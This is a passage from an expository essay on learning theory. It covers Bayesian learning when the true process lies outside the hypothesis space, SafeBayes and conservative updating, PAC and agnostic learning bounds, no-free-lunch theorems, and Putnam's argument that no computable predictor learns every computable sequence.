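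Suppose the agent has seen 10,000 examples, of which about 7,000 are hard. The probability that a given bad classifier has labelled all the hard ones correctly is about 2^(−7000), but among the first 2^7000 bad classifiers there is probably one that has. The theorem concerns priors that fall off slowly, roughly as 1/k for the k-th classifier, so this lucky classifier has a prior of about 2^(−7000) and a likelihood close to 1. The good classifier has a much larger prior, but it has made about 2,000 errors. Even with the most favourable error rate, it gives the labels a likelihood of only about 2^(−7219). The lucky classifier's posterior probability is therefore higher by a factor of roughly 2^200, yet it will err on 35% of new examples. Its errors will show up with more data, but by then another classifier further down the list will have had an even longer lucky run. In the worst case of this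 kind, the best classifier errs 20% of the time and the Bayesian about 36%.

The result is compatible with the theorems on Bayesian learning. The theorems in the previous section assume that the prior gives some probability to the truth or its neighbourhood, and here it does not. The theorems for misspecified problems, such as Kleijn and van der Vaart's, allow every hypothesis to be false, but only under conditions that prevent hypotheses that fit the data by chance from dominating the posterior. This construction must violate those conditions.

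The problem can still be learned by another method. Grünwald and Langford show that a method that picks the classifier with the lowest upper bound on its error approaches the best classifier's error rate, under any prior that gives every classifier some probability. The Bayesian's error is also bounded. If the best classifier errs 1% of the time, for example, the Bayesian's long-run average error rate can't exceed about 8%.

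### Overfitting in ordinary regression

That classification problem is artificial, so Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same failure in linear regression, one of the most widely used methods in statistics. In each of their agent's models, a quantity Y is a weighted sum of the first p variables on a list, plus normally distributed noise whose variance does not depend on the variables' values. In some experiments p ranges from 0 to 50 and in others from 0 to 100, and the agent spreads its prior over all the possibilities.

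In the control experiment, the true process is one of these models: Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four variables, plus constant noise. In the misspecified experiment, each observation depends on a fair coin toss. On heads, Y and all the variables are exactly zero. On tails, Y follows the same formula, but with twice the noise variance of the control, so the average noise variance is the same in both experiments.

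The agent is therefore wrong only in assuming constant noise. Its hypotheses include the four-variable model with the right weights, which is closest to the truth in KL divergence and has the lowest expected squared error. The extra points at zero lie exactly where this model predicts and carry little information, so one might expect the agent to need about twice as many observations as in the control but otherwise to do just as well.

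Grünwald and van Ommen averaged their results over 30 runs. In the control, the Bayesian agent performed very well with either 50 or 100 variables available. In the misspecified experiment, it put most of its belief on models that used far too many variables and fitted the noise. With 50 variables available, its average squared error over the first 100 observations was about three times the best achievable, and it expected much smaller errors than it made. It eventually recovered, but took longer with 100 variables. This suggests that it would never recover with no limit on the number of variables, though no experiment could test that directly.

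Most changes to the prior did not help. The effect was smaller but still present when the extra points were scattered close to zero instead of lying exactly on it. Other standard ways of choosing a model, including cross-validation (testing each model on data held back from fitting), also had severe problems.

The trouble comes from averaging the models. No single model can represent noise that is small at zero and large elsewhere, but a weighted average of many models can imitate it. When all the variables are zero, their coefficients make no difference, so the models give nearly the same forecast, and the complex models predict little error around it because they have fitted the noise. Away from zero, uncertainty about the coefficients widens the combined forecast. The narrow forecasts at zero reduce total log loss by more than the wrong predictions elsewhere increase it, so the agent's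 average forecast has a lower total log loss than the best single model, even though every model in the average may be worse than that one. Its squared error is poor because the curve it predicts is wrong almost everywhere except at zero.

After about 90 observations, the agent's total log loss was more than 30 lower than the best single model's. Under the agent's prior, the probability of a gap this large was less than one in ten trillion. This suggests that an agent could notice this kind of failure by checking its forecasts against its assumptions.

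The failure cannot occur if the hypothesis space is convex, meaning that every average of hypotheses is itself a hypothesis. For the agent with the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, adding every bias in between is enough. For regression, the agent would have to allow the noise to follow any mixture of normal distributions, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

### Learning more slowly from the data

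Their repair is to give the data less weight. The agent raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying by the prior:

P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h)^η × P(h).

A learning rate of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a rate of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. With a rate of one half, two observations count about as much as one normally would.

Choosing the rate η is difficult. Grünwald and van Ommen use SafeBayes, which tries 1 and a series of smaller values. For each value, it updates through the data in order and records the expected log loss, on the next observation, of a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior. It then chooses the rate with the smallest total. Each hypothesis is scored on its own, so averaging their forecasts cannot lower the total. Ordinary Bayesian methods for choosing η score the average forecast instead, so they tend to select a rate close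 to 1, which does not fix the problem.

SafeBayes did almost as well as ordinary Bayes in the control experiment and far better in the misspecified one. In the misspecified experiment, it needed about twice as much data to reach a given error as it did in the control, as one would hope. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because Grünwald and van Ommen chose their data to cause trouble and leave open how often real data cause it. The existing proof that SafeBayes converges also assumes a limit on how far the hypotheses' likelihoods can differ, which models with normal noise do not satisfy. An agent that cares only about log loss has no reason to switch to SafeBayes, since ordinary Bayes already does well by that standard.

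### Keeping several false hypotheses in play

A different departure from Bayes' rule makes a virtue of averaging. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study an agent that moves only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior at each step:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian posterior.

They prove that if γ shrinks suitably over time, the agent's forecasts converge to the weighted average of its hypotheses that is closest to the truth in KL divergence. A Bayesian's forecasts converge only to the closest single hypothesis. For the fair coin with hypotheses 0.3 and 0.6, the Bayesian eventually forecasts 0.6, while the conservative agent assigns probability 2/3 to 0.6 and 1/3 to 0.3, and so forecasts 0.5. With hypotheses 0.2 and 0.8, the conservative agent settles on probability 1/2 for each, whereas the Bayesian keeps swinging between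 them.

This happens because Bayesian updates cancel on average once the forecast is right. When the 0.6 hypothesis has a probability of two thirds, a head would raise it to 0.80 and a tail would lower it to 0.53, which average to two thirds. A Bayesian makes each update in full, so it soon leaves this point and drifts towards certainty. The conservative agent makes smaller and smaller updates, so the effects of luck average out.

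The theorem assumes independent observations, finitely many possible outcomes and finitely many hypotheses, each of which has a positive prior and gives every outcome a positive probability. The agent must also fix the sequence of weights γ in advance. The weights must shrink slowly enough for their sum to be infinite, so that the agent never stops learning, but quickly enough for the sum of their squares to be finite. Setting γ to 1/n at the n-th observation works. If γ stays constant, belief keeps fluctuating, though a smaller γ keeps it nearer the best average. The rule has no advantage when no average improves on the best single hypothesis. For example, if the coin's true bias were 0.7, both agents would end up forecasting 0.6.

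Raising the likelihood to a fixed power, another form of caution, does not have this effect. Bervoets and colleagues point out that it leaves the long-run behaviour of Bayes' rule unchanged. With the 0.2 and 0.8 hypotheses, a learning rate of one half makes the odds 2, instead of 4, to the power of heads minus tails, and they still swing without limit. SafeBayes pushes belief towards hypotheses that predict well individually, while the conservative rule pushes it towards the average with the best log loss, so the two suit different purposes. In the regression experiments, a forecast with excellent log loss had a poor squared error, so an agent that cares about squared error can't assume that the conservative rule would help.

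### When the agent's actions shape its data

All these agents only observe, but an agent that acts also influences which data it sees, and so which of its hypotheses fits best. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) analyse an agent that repeatedly chooses from a finite set of actions, observes the consequence and updates by Bayes' rule. They show that its belief eventually concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest average KL divergence, where each action is weighted by how often the agent has taken it. Because the agent's belief also guides its next action, the best-fitting hypothesis can change as the agent learns.

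Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers, each of which pays out half the time. It considers only two hypotheses. The first is that the left lever pays half the time and the right lever 90% of the time, and the second swaps these figures. The agent always pulls the lever it expects to pay more. Pulling the left lever yields evidence for the first hypothesis, so the agent eventually switches to the right lever. Pulling that one yields evidence for the second hypothesis, so it eventually switches back. The agent never settles on a lever, although in the long run it pulls each about half the time. Esponda and colleagues find the same pattern in some earlier economic models, where actions never converge but their frequencies do. They also give cases where even the frequencies keep changing.

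An agent can also get stuck. Suppose the left lever pays 50% of the time and the right lever 70%. The agent has two hypotheses. One says the left lever pays 50% of the time and the right 30%, and the other says the left pays 20% and the right 70%. If the agent starts out confident in the first hypothesis, it pulls the left lever, finds that it pays as expected, and may never try the right lever. Esponda and Pouzo had earlier called this kind of stable point a Berk-Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the agent's actions are best given its beliefs, and its beliefs favour the hypotheses that fit best given its actions. Under some conditions, if the agent's behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

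Esponda and colleagues list many situations with this structure. In one, a person faces tax rates that rise with income but believes the rate is flat. The flat rate that fits best depends on how much the person earns, which in turn depends on how much they think it is worth working.

### What can fail when the forecasts are good enough

An agent whose hypotheses exclude the true process may still predict fairly well, since its total log loss stays close to that of its best hypothesis. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that it may be badly calibrated, misjudge averages and hidden variables, and reach false causal conclusions.

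Calibration means that events forecast at 60% happen about 60% of the time. The agent with hypotheses 0.3 and 0.6 is miscalibrated, because it forecasts heads at 60% indefinitely but heads come up half the time. Its log loss is only about 0.02 per toss higher than it would be if it forecast 50%.

The agent's estimate of an average can be much further off even when its excess log loss is smaller. Suppose that a policy pays £1 million with probability one in a thousand, and the agent's closest hypothesis puts the probability at one in two thousand. The agent expects an average payout of £500, when the true average is £1,000. Yet its excess log loss is only about 0.0002 per observation, a hundredth of that in the coin example. Some models, such as the linear models that Grünwald and van Ommen use, protect against this. In these, the hypothesis closest in KL divergence also has the smallest squared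 error and gives the correct average size of that error. But their experiments show that the agent may take a long time to find it.

An agent can forecast perfectly and still hold a wrong belief about a hidden variable. In an example from Bervoets and colleagues, there are two possible states, and in the actual one a signal is high two thirds of the time. The agent believes that the signal is high 10% of the time in this state and 90% of the time in the other. A Bayesian becomes certain of the wrong state. The conservative agent ends up giving the actual state a probability of 7/24, or about 0.29. It therefore forecasts a high signal with the correct probability of two thirds, but still thinks the wrong state is more likely. If the two percentages were swapped, the Bayesian would become certain of the actual state, while the conservative agent would end up giving it a probability of 17/24.

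Bervoets and colleagues also describe an agent who believes that diet and sleep affect health independently, when diet also affects sleep. Diet and sleep are uncorrelated under each of the agent's hypotheses, but averaging the hypotheses can produce a correlation. If the agent gives equal probability to a world where most people eat and sleep well and a world where most people do neither, it will expect people who eat well to be more likely to sleep well. With a suitable set of hypotheses, the conservative agent can therefore come to predict the data correctly, and Bervoets and colleagues say that it converges to the correct causal model. That claim seems too strong, because every hypothesis the agent holds still implies that changing someone's diet would have no effect on their sleep.

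## Can an agent learn anything useful without the true process among its hypotheses?

An agent whose hypotheses don't include the true process can never identify it, but it can still be guaranteed to do nearly as well as its best hypothesis. Learning theorists have worked out how much data this takes and which hypothesis spaces allow it.

### Finding a good rule on a list

In the papaya example from *Understanding Machine Learning*, a learner predicts from colour and softness whether a papaya will be tasty. Suppose the learner has 1,000 rules to choose from and some papayas it has already tasted. It picks the rule that makes the fewest errors on those papayas, which learning theorists call empirical risk minimization. The papayas are independent draws from a single distribution, which the learner doesn't know and never tries to represent.

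PAC learning in its realizable form assumes that some rule in the class makes no errors. A class is PAC learnable if there is a learner that, for every error ε and failure probability δ above zero, returns a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases, with probability at least 1 − δ, when given at least m examples. The number m may depend on ε and δ, but the same m must be enough for every distribution of cases and for every rule in the class that might be the true one.

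For a list of N rules, m is easy to find. A rule with an error above ε labels a random papaya correctly with a probability below 1 − ε, so the chance that it labels m papayas correctly is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any of the N rules is this bad and yet flawless on the sample is therefore at most N × e^(−εm). The learner always has a flawless rule to pick, because the true one is on the list, so it can only go wrong if a bad rule is flawless too. To keep the chance of that below δ, it needs

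m ≥ log(N/δ) / ε.

With 1,000 rules and both ε and δ at 0.05, this comes to 199 papayas.

The agnostic form assumes nothing about how the labels relate to the rules. The learner must come within ε of the lowest error of any rule in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the joint distribution of papayas and tastes. Now there may be no flawless rule, so a single error no longer rules anything out, and the learner has to compare error rates such as 20% and 25%. By a result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a rule's error rate on m examples differs from its true rate by more than t is at most 2e^(−2mt²). If every rule's estimate is within ε/2 of the truth, then the rule that looks best is within ε of the best, because it can be at most ε/2 worse than it looks and the best rule can look at most ε/2 worse than it is. This requires

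m ≥ 2 log(2N/δ) / ε².

For the same 1,000 rules, the learner needs 8,478 papayas, about 43 times as many.

Most of the increase comes from the second formula dividing by ε² instead of ε. Both figures are upper bounds, so fewer papayas might be enough. But the textbook also proves lower bounds that grow at the same two rates as ε shrinks, so the difference isn't just a product of the proofs. Adding rules has a smaller effect, since even a million rules would raise the two figures only to 337 and 14,004.

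The agnostic guarantee applies to a method that counts errors, and it doesn't automatically extend to Bayes' rule. In Grünwald and Langford's construction, a Bayesian with infinitely many classifiers never approached the error rate of the best one, although another method did.

### From one kind of learning to the other

The two proofs above work differently, but *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2024) connects realizable and agnostic learning directly. Its three-line procedure turns any learner that succeeds when the truth is in the class into one that comes close to the best rule in the class when it isn't.

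Suppose the papaya rules are cut-offs on a scale of hardness, so that a rule calls every papaya below its cut-off tasty. There are infinitely many cut-offs, so the formulas for finite lists don't apply. However, the textbook shows that if some cut-off is exactly right, 74 tasted papayas are enough for an error of 0.05 with a failure probability of 0.05. Now suppose that no cut-off is exactly right. The recipe has three steps:

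1. Collect 74 papayas without tasting them.
2. Cut-offs can divide these papayas into tasty and not tasty in only 75 ways. For each way, run the original learner as if those labels were true, and keep the rule it returns.
3. Taste a fresh set of papayas, and choose whichever of the 75 rules makes the fewest errors on them. By the agnostic formula, 6,406 papayas are enough.

The best cut-off divides the 74 papayas in one of the 75 ways. On the run that uses that division, the learner gets the same data it would have had if the best cut-off were true. So with probability at least 0.95, it returns a rule that disagrees with the best cut-off on at most 5% of papayas. The third step then finds a rule nearly as good as that one, so the final rule is within 0.10 of the best cut-off with probability at least 0.90.

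So for rules that give one of two labels, if an agent can learn a class when it contains the truth, the agent can also learn that class, in the relative sense, when the truth is left out. The agent then needs more data and has a weaker goal.

Learning can take much more computation when the true process isn't among the hypotheses. The recipe tries every labelling that the class allows, which may be a vast number. Hopkins and colleagues point out that no efficient recipe could work in general unless P = NP, which would mean that a large family of apparently intractable problems is easy. For example, when a straight line can separate two kinds of points, it's easy to find one. When no line can, finding the line with the fewest errors is intractable if the points have many dimensions.

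The equivalence can also fail when labels are real numbers. In one such class, every label a hypothesis gives contains that hypothesis's serial number in its distant decimal places. If the true hypothesis is in the class, one example is enough to identify it. But even the slightest noise wipes out those digits, and then the class may be impossible to learn. Hopkins and colleagues show that, under weak conditions on the loss function, this is essentially the only kind of exception.

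### A guarantee for every sequence

PAC learning still assumes that the true process draws examples independently from a fixed distribution. A Bayesian mixture has a relative guarantee that doesn't need even this assumption.

Let x be the sequence of outcomes that the agent has seen. A forecaster's total log loss on x is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence, because that probability is the product of its successive forecasts. As before, the agent's own probability for the sequence, ξ(x), is at least as large as the share that any one hypothesis μᵢ contributes with its prior weight w(i):

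ξ(x) ≥ w(i)μᵢ(x).

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log ξ(x) ≤ −log μᵢ(x) + log(1/w(i)).

The agent's regret against hypothesis i is therefore at most minus the log of that hypothesis's prior weight. The proof that a Bayesian's forecasts converge when the true process is on its list uses the same inequality. But here i can be any hypothesis, true or false, and the derivation doesn't depend on which process generated x.

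A weight of 0.01 costs the agent at most 4.6 nats, the unit of log loss for natural logarithms, over any number of observations. Sterkenburg treats the hypotheses as a pool of forecasters and the agent as someone who combines their forecasts, giving more weight to those with better records. Say there are 100 forecasters with equal weights, and one of them always gives a probability of 90% to what then happens. Over 1,000 days that forecaster loses 105.4 nats, so the agent loses at most 110.0. (Sterkenburg is mainly interested in a pool of all computable processes, which the next section takes up.)

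The bound is infinite for a hypothesis with zero weight, but the agent may still predict nearly as well as that hypothesis. Laplace's agent gives zero weight to each exact bias of a coin, yet its regret against the best constant bias is at most log(n + 1) after n flips, or 6.9 nats after 1,000 flips.

### What low regret can hide

An agent can have low regret and still make very bad forecasts. For example, suppose an agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that a coin has a 0.2 or a 0.8 chance of heads. The coin lands heads 800 times in the first 1,000 flips, then its behaviour changes and it lands heads only 200 times in the next 1,000. After the first 1,000 flips, the agent's odds on 0.8 are 4^600 to 1. It needs nearly all of the second 1,000 to undo this, and until then it keeps forecasting heads with a probability of about 0.8, although four flips in five are tails.

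Over the 2,000 flips, the agent loses 1,833 nats. Predicting 0.5 on every flip would have lost 1,386, and switching from 0.8 to 0.2 at the right moment would have lost 1,001. The agent's regret is still zero, because each of its hypotheses also loses 1,833. Regret here compares the agent only with hypotheses that stay fixed for the whole sequence. The agent could do better with hypotheses about switching, or with hypotheses that describe only part of the data.

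Low total regret doesn't ensure convergence either. Sterkenburg notes that one hypothesis's forecasts can converge to the actual outcomes on a sequence while the mixture's don't. This can happen only if the hypothesis converges so slowly that its total loss is infinite. Otherwise, the regret bound would keep the mixture's total loss finite too. The bound also applies only to log loss, so it doesn't rule out large squared errors like those in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiments.

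When the agent has to name a label, learning can be impossible without independent draws, even if the truth is in the class. In the papaya cut-off example, suppose an opponent chooses which papayas the learner sees. The first has a hardness in the middle of the scale, and its label is the opposite of what the learner predicted. Each later papaya has a hardness in the middle of the range where the cut-off could still be, and its label also contradicts the learner's prediction. After any number of papayas, some cut-off fits all the labels, but the learner has been wrong every time. A learner that guesses at random can expect to be wrong only half the time, but no learner can be sure of doing better than that. If the scale had only a million marks, the opponent could force only about 20 mistakes this way.

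In *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes*, Dawid and Tewari (2022) look for guarantees that hold at a single rate for every process, however its observations depend on one another. They prove that a class of hypotheses allows such a guarantee exactly when a learner could also succeed against an opponent who chooses the sequence. Cut-offs therefore allow no such guarantee even when no opponent is involved, although they are among the easiest classes to learn from independent examples.

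### Why not admit every hypothesis?

Since a relative guarantee is only as good as the best hypothesis, an agent might try to include as many hypotheses as it can. To see what this would cost, *Understanding Machine Learning* splits the error of the chosen rule into two parts:

error of the chosen rule = approximation error + estimation error.

The approximation error is the error of the best rule in the class, including any errors that noise makes unavoidable. The estimation error is how much worse the chosen rule is than that best rule. Adding rules to the class can lower the approximation error and never raises it, but with more rules to compare, the learner is more likely to pick one that does well on the sample only by chance.

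For example, suppose the best rule in a list of 1,000 errs on 10% of papayas, and the best in a list of 10^30 errs on 4%. With 1,000 examples and a failure probability of 0.05, the agnostic formula limits the estimation error to 15 percentage points for the short list and 38 for the long one. The learner can be confident that its total error is at most 25% with the short list and 42% with the long one. With 100,000 examples, these limits fall to 11% and 8%, so the long list gives the better guarantee.

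The largest possible class contains every way of labelling the examples. If the labels have no noise, the truth must be in this class and the approximation error is zero. But by the no-free-lunch theorem, no method can learn this class from a sample that covers at most half the domain (the set of possible examples). For every method, there is a distribution on which some labelling rule makes no errors, but the method, given such a sample, has at least a 1/7 chance of returning a rule with an error of at least 1/8.

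Harvey (2018), in *Machine Learning Theory*, gives a short proof. All the examples in the domain are equally likely, and an independent coin toss decides the true label of each. The next example has at least a one-half chance of being new to the learner. The learner cannot infer a new example's label from the labels it has seen, so it gets that label wrong half the time. Its average error over all possible outcomes of the tosses is therefore at least 1/4. At least one labelling must be at least as hard as the average, so its expected error is also at least 1/4.

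Since the average error is at least 1/4, the error must be 1/8 or more with probability at least 1/7. If that probability were lower, the average would be less than 1/7 + (6/7 × 1/8) = 1/4, even if the error were 100% whenever it reached 1/8. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) formalizes the textbook's version of the theorem so that a computer can check the proof.

Domains are often so large that even a huge sample covers less than half of them. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 possible examples, so the theorem still applies to a sample of half a million. If the sample covers less than a hundredth of the domain, some labelling raises the expected error to at least 49.5%, barely better than guessing.

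On each of these hard problems, a method that ignores the data and always returns the true rule does perfectly. More usefully, a learner with a short list of hypotheses that happens to include the true rule would succeed by the realizable formula. So an agent that rules nothing out can't learn the true rule, even though that rule is among its hypotheses. An agent can learn if it rules out enough hypotheses but keeps the true rule or one close to it.

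An agent can consider infinitely many rules, however, as long as the class of rules is not too flexible. Learning theorists measure this flexibility by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. For papaya cut-offs it is 1, because no cut-off can label the harder of two papayas tasty and the softer one not tasty. For rectangles on a chart of colour and softness it is 4. Rectangles can label four points in a diamond in every possible way, but with five points, a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest must also contain the fifth.

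If a class can label some set of 2m examples in every possible way, the no-free-lunch proof applies to that set, so m examples are not enough to learn the class. A class with infinite VC dimension can do this for every m, so it is not PAC learnable. Vapnik and Chervonenkis discovered in 1970 that a finite VC dimension is also sufficient for learnability, in both the realizable and the agnostic form. The number of adjustable parameters does not reliably indicate the VC dimension. For example, rules that label a number by whether a sine wave is positive there have only one parameter, the wave's frequency, but infinite VC dimension.

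### Methods that need no short list

Some methods nevertheless learn without any such restriction. To label a new papaya, the nearest-neighbour method finds the k most similar papayas among those already tasted and takes a majority vote of their labels. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that, if k grows with the number of examples but more slowly than that number, the error tends to the lowest that any rule could achieve. This holds for every distribution of papayas and tastes, as long as the examples are drawn independently from it. Statisticians call such a method universally consistent.

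To see how this fits with the no-free-lunch theorem, suppose the hardness scale is divided into narrow stripes of equal width, and a coin toss decides whether the papayas in each stripe are tasty. With far fewer examples than stripes, most new papayas fall in a stripe the learner has never sampled, where its prediction is no better than a guess. With far more examples than stripes, its predictions will be nearly perfect. So any pattern of stripes can be learned from a large enough sample, but no sample size is large enough for every pattern. LORIA's *No free lunch theorems* gives the general result that for any sample size and any method, including a consistent one, there is a noiseless problem on which the expected error is as close to one half as you like.

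The nearest-neighbour method therefore has no uniform rate of convergence. The learner knows that its error will eventually approach the minimum, but without further assumptions it can't know how many examples that will take. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives nearest neighbours as one of many consistent methods and uses the no-free-lunch theorem to explain why none of them is best for every distribution.

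The rules that nearest neighbours produces are pieced together from the sample, and the true rule may not be among them at any sample size. They can still predict well because they can come as close to the true rule as necessary. A PAC guarantee, by contrast, gives an error limit that the learner can calculate in advance, but it requires a limited class of hypotheses.

### Learning whenever learning is possible

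Stone's theorem still requires independent draws. In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2021) asks what an agent can learn if it assumes only that learning is possible. He reasons that anyone who sets out to learn already assumes this. The ideal method would succeed under every process under which some method can succeed, and he calls such a method optimistically universal.

In his set-up, any process may produce the examples, and an unknown function determines each example's label. A method succeeds under a given process if, whatever the function is, its long-run average loss tends to zero as its training data grow. For some processes, no method can succeed. Suppose a learner must predict each papaya's taste from its serial number alone, and the numbers arrive in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on. Taste can depend on the number in any way, so the earlier labels don't help predict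 the next one.

The answer depends on what the learner sees after training. In the inductive setting, it fixes its rule after n labelled examples. In the self-adaptive setting, it receives no more labels but can keep adjusting its rule as it sees new examples. In the online setting, it sees the correct label after every prediction. Hanneke proves that an optimistically universal method exists in the self-adaptive setting but not in the inductive one, although the same processes allow learning in both. The new examples help even without labels because they show how well the training data represent later data.

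The processes that allow learning in these two settings are those that don't keep producing examples in new regions. More exactly, for any sequence of sets of examples that shrinks to the empty set, the expected long-run share of observations in those sets must shrink to zero. The serial numbers violate this condition because the set of numbers above k shrinks to the empty set as k grows, but for every k, the long-run share of observations above k is 100%.

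More processes allow learning in the online setting, where the learner finds out each label after predicting it, than when labels stop after n examples. For example, the serial numbers might come in runs, with 1 appearing once, 2 twice, 3 four times, 4 eight times and so on. An online learner makes at most one mistake per run, and because each run is twice as long as the last, its share of mistakes tends to zero. A learner whose labels stop after n examples never sees the labels of later numbers. Hanneke left open whether an optimistically universal method exists for online learning.

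He also argues that no statistical test can reliably determine, even with unlimited data, whether a process allows learning in any of the three settings. The agent can therefore learn without the true function on its list, but only if the process is sufficiently regular, which it has to assume.

### Are all learning methods equally justified?

Some writers are more sceptical and conclude from no-free-lunch theorems that no learning method is better justified than any other. The theorems that David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s average a method's performance over all possible problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty or not on each of three mornings. There are eight possible histories, and a method predicts each morning's bowl from the ones before. Every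 method gets all three predictions right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in another three, and none right in the remaining one. A method that predicts patterns will continue therefore has the same overall record as one that predicts they will break.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, which picks the model that does best on held-back data, would then have no more formal justification than picking the model that does worst. He later extended the argument to scientists in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). A scientist who chooses among a fixed set of algorithms is in effect another algorithm, so the theorems would give no a priori reason to prefer one scientist's hypothesis to another's.

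Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the averaging. Giving all eight histories equal weight amounts to assuming that each morning's oatmeal is an independent fair coin toss. Nobody could then learn anything from earlier mornings, so naturally all methods are equally good. Wolpert replies that other weightings could favour any method just as easily, so people who use an algorithm must show that the true weighting suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the burden of proof is his, because he is the one claiming equivalence. They say he has given no good reason to weight problems equally, or even to think that learning problems have objective probabilities.

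This seems right, and the textbook's theorem doesn't need real-world problems to be weighted equally. Its proof averages over labellings only to show that a hard one exists. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that for every method that takes only data as input, there is a situation where it does badly and another such method does well. Some methods can still be better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Belot's results on predicting binary sequences, where for every method there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and more.

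They also point out that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which here means a hypothesis space or a prior over one. Without a model, Bayes' rule and empirical risk minimization give no output. It is therefore reasonable to demand that such a method do as well as possible with whatever model it receives, but not that it succeed in every situation. Empirical risk minimization meets this demand for any class with a finite VC dimension, as the agnostic guarantee shows, while a method that picked the rule with the most errors would not.

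Sterkenburg and Grünwald's justification for Bayes' rule is weaker when the true process may be missing from the model. A Bayesian whose prior expresses her real beliefs must consider her own method optimal. Someone who chooses a prior for convenience can instead rely on convergence theorems, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald state these for the case where the true process is in the model. The agnostic guarantee has no such condition, so it gives someone who doubts the model and cares about the number of errors a better reason to trust the method.

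None of this justifies the choice of model. David Hume argued that all inductive reasoning assumes that nature is uniform, which we cannot support without reasoning in a circle. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss Elliott Sober's reply that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but no single assumption has to underlie them all. A learner who predicts the taste of papayas with rectangles relies on experience with other fruit, not on a principle about the whole universe. But that experience supports the choice of rectangles only through another inductive inference with its own assumptions, so a regress replaces the circle. Samir Okasha finds the regress less troubling than the circle, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think this settles the matter.

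## Can one computable method learn every computable process?

An agent has to rule something out to learn, but it might be able to rule out very little. It could assume only that the data come from a computable process, one whose probabilities a Turing machine can calculate to any precision. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that can calculate anything a real computer can. Computable processes include fair coin flips, the digits of π and any statistical model that a computer can run, though whether they include everything in nature is a separate question.

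Every computable process has a program, and a program is a finite string of symbols, so there are only countably many such processes. A prior can therefore give each of them positive probability. By the domination argument, the forecasts of the resulting mixture converge to the true probabilities whichever computable process generates the data. Sterkenburg calls a predictor with this property universally reliable. The mixture also has bounded regret against every computable forecaster, but no computer can calculate the mixture's forecasts.

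### Putnam's construction

Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor is universally reliable. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who hoped to find a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam treated such a formula as the design for a learning machine. He argued that the machine should be computable and should eventually detect any computable pattern, and he proved that no machine can meet both requirements.

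A simplified version of the proof starts with any computable predictor of 0s and 1s. At each step, you compute the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol, given the symbols already written, and write down a symbol whose probability is at most one half. A computer could carry out these steps forever, so the sequence is computable. Yet the predictor never gives the actual next symbol a probability above one half.

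This can be tried on Laplace's rule of succession, which gives another 1 a probability of (k + 1) / (n + 2) after n symbols with k ones. Ties go to 0. The two symbols are tied before any data, so the first symbol is 0. The probability of a 1 is now 1/3, so the second is 1. That restores the tie, so the third is 0. The probability of a 1 is then 2/5, so the fourth is 1. The sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, the same alternating pattern that Laplace's rule failed to predict earlier. Over 1,000 symbols the rule loses about 696 nats, slightly more than the 693 lost by always giving each symbol a probability of 1/2.

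Adding the missing pattern to the agent's hypotheses creates a new predictor, which also has a sequence it never learns. Suppose the agent puts half its prior on strict alternation starting with 0 and half on Laplace's rule. It gives the first symbol a 3/4 chance of being 0, so the construction starts with 1. That refutes the alternation hypothesis and leaves only Laplace's rule, and the sequence continues 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. If the agent added this sequence too, there would be another sequence that the resulting predictor never learns.

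The predictor gives the first n symbols of the sequence constructed against it a probability of at most (1/2)^n, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of zero. Every computable prior therefore lacks a grain of truth for some computable process. If a computer can only approximate the predictor's probabilities, it may be unable to detect an exact tie. The computer can instead choose a symbol whose probability is at most 0.6, say, so the predictor still never gives a high probability to the symbol that comes next.

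Carnap replied that an inductive logic doesn't have to learn every computable pattern. He wanted to consider only laws in which the probability of a symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam's example of a law outside this class was that red occurs at the prime-numbered positions. Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously, but Putnam thought existing scientific methods could establish it. Carnap's reply may well be reasonable for physics, but accepting it means giving up on a universal method.

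Putnam also believed that scientists escape his argument because they rely on hypotheses that people propose. They can accept the earliest proposal that fits all the data so far, and if someone proposes the true hypothesis, scientists will eventually accept it and keep it. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, rejects the idea that this sets scientists apart. A rule for choosing among proposals, like Bayes' rule, becomes a specific method only when something supplies the proposals. If a computer supplies them, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it. If people supply them, success depends on whether they can think of the true hypothesis.

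### Keeping the programs that never answer

To calculate the mixture of all computable processes, a computer would need a list of programs that covers all of them and nothing else. No program can print such a list, because some programs run forever without giving an answer and no general method can detect all of them. If a program could print the list, the mixture would be computable, and Putnam's construction would yield a computable sequence that the mixture fails to learn. This contradicts the fact that the mixture learns every computable sequence.

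Ray Solomonoff proposed a way around this problem in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous a few years later. They kept the programs that may never answer, since the difficulty came only from trying to exclude them. A computer can easily list all programs.

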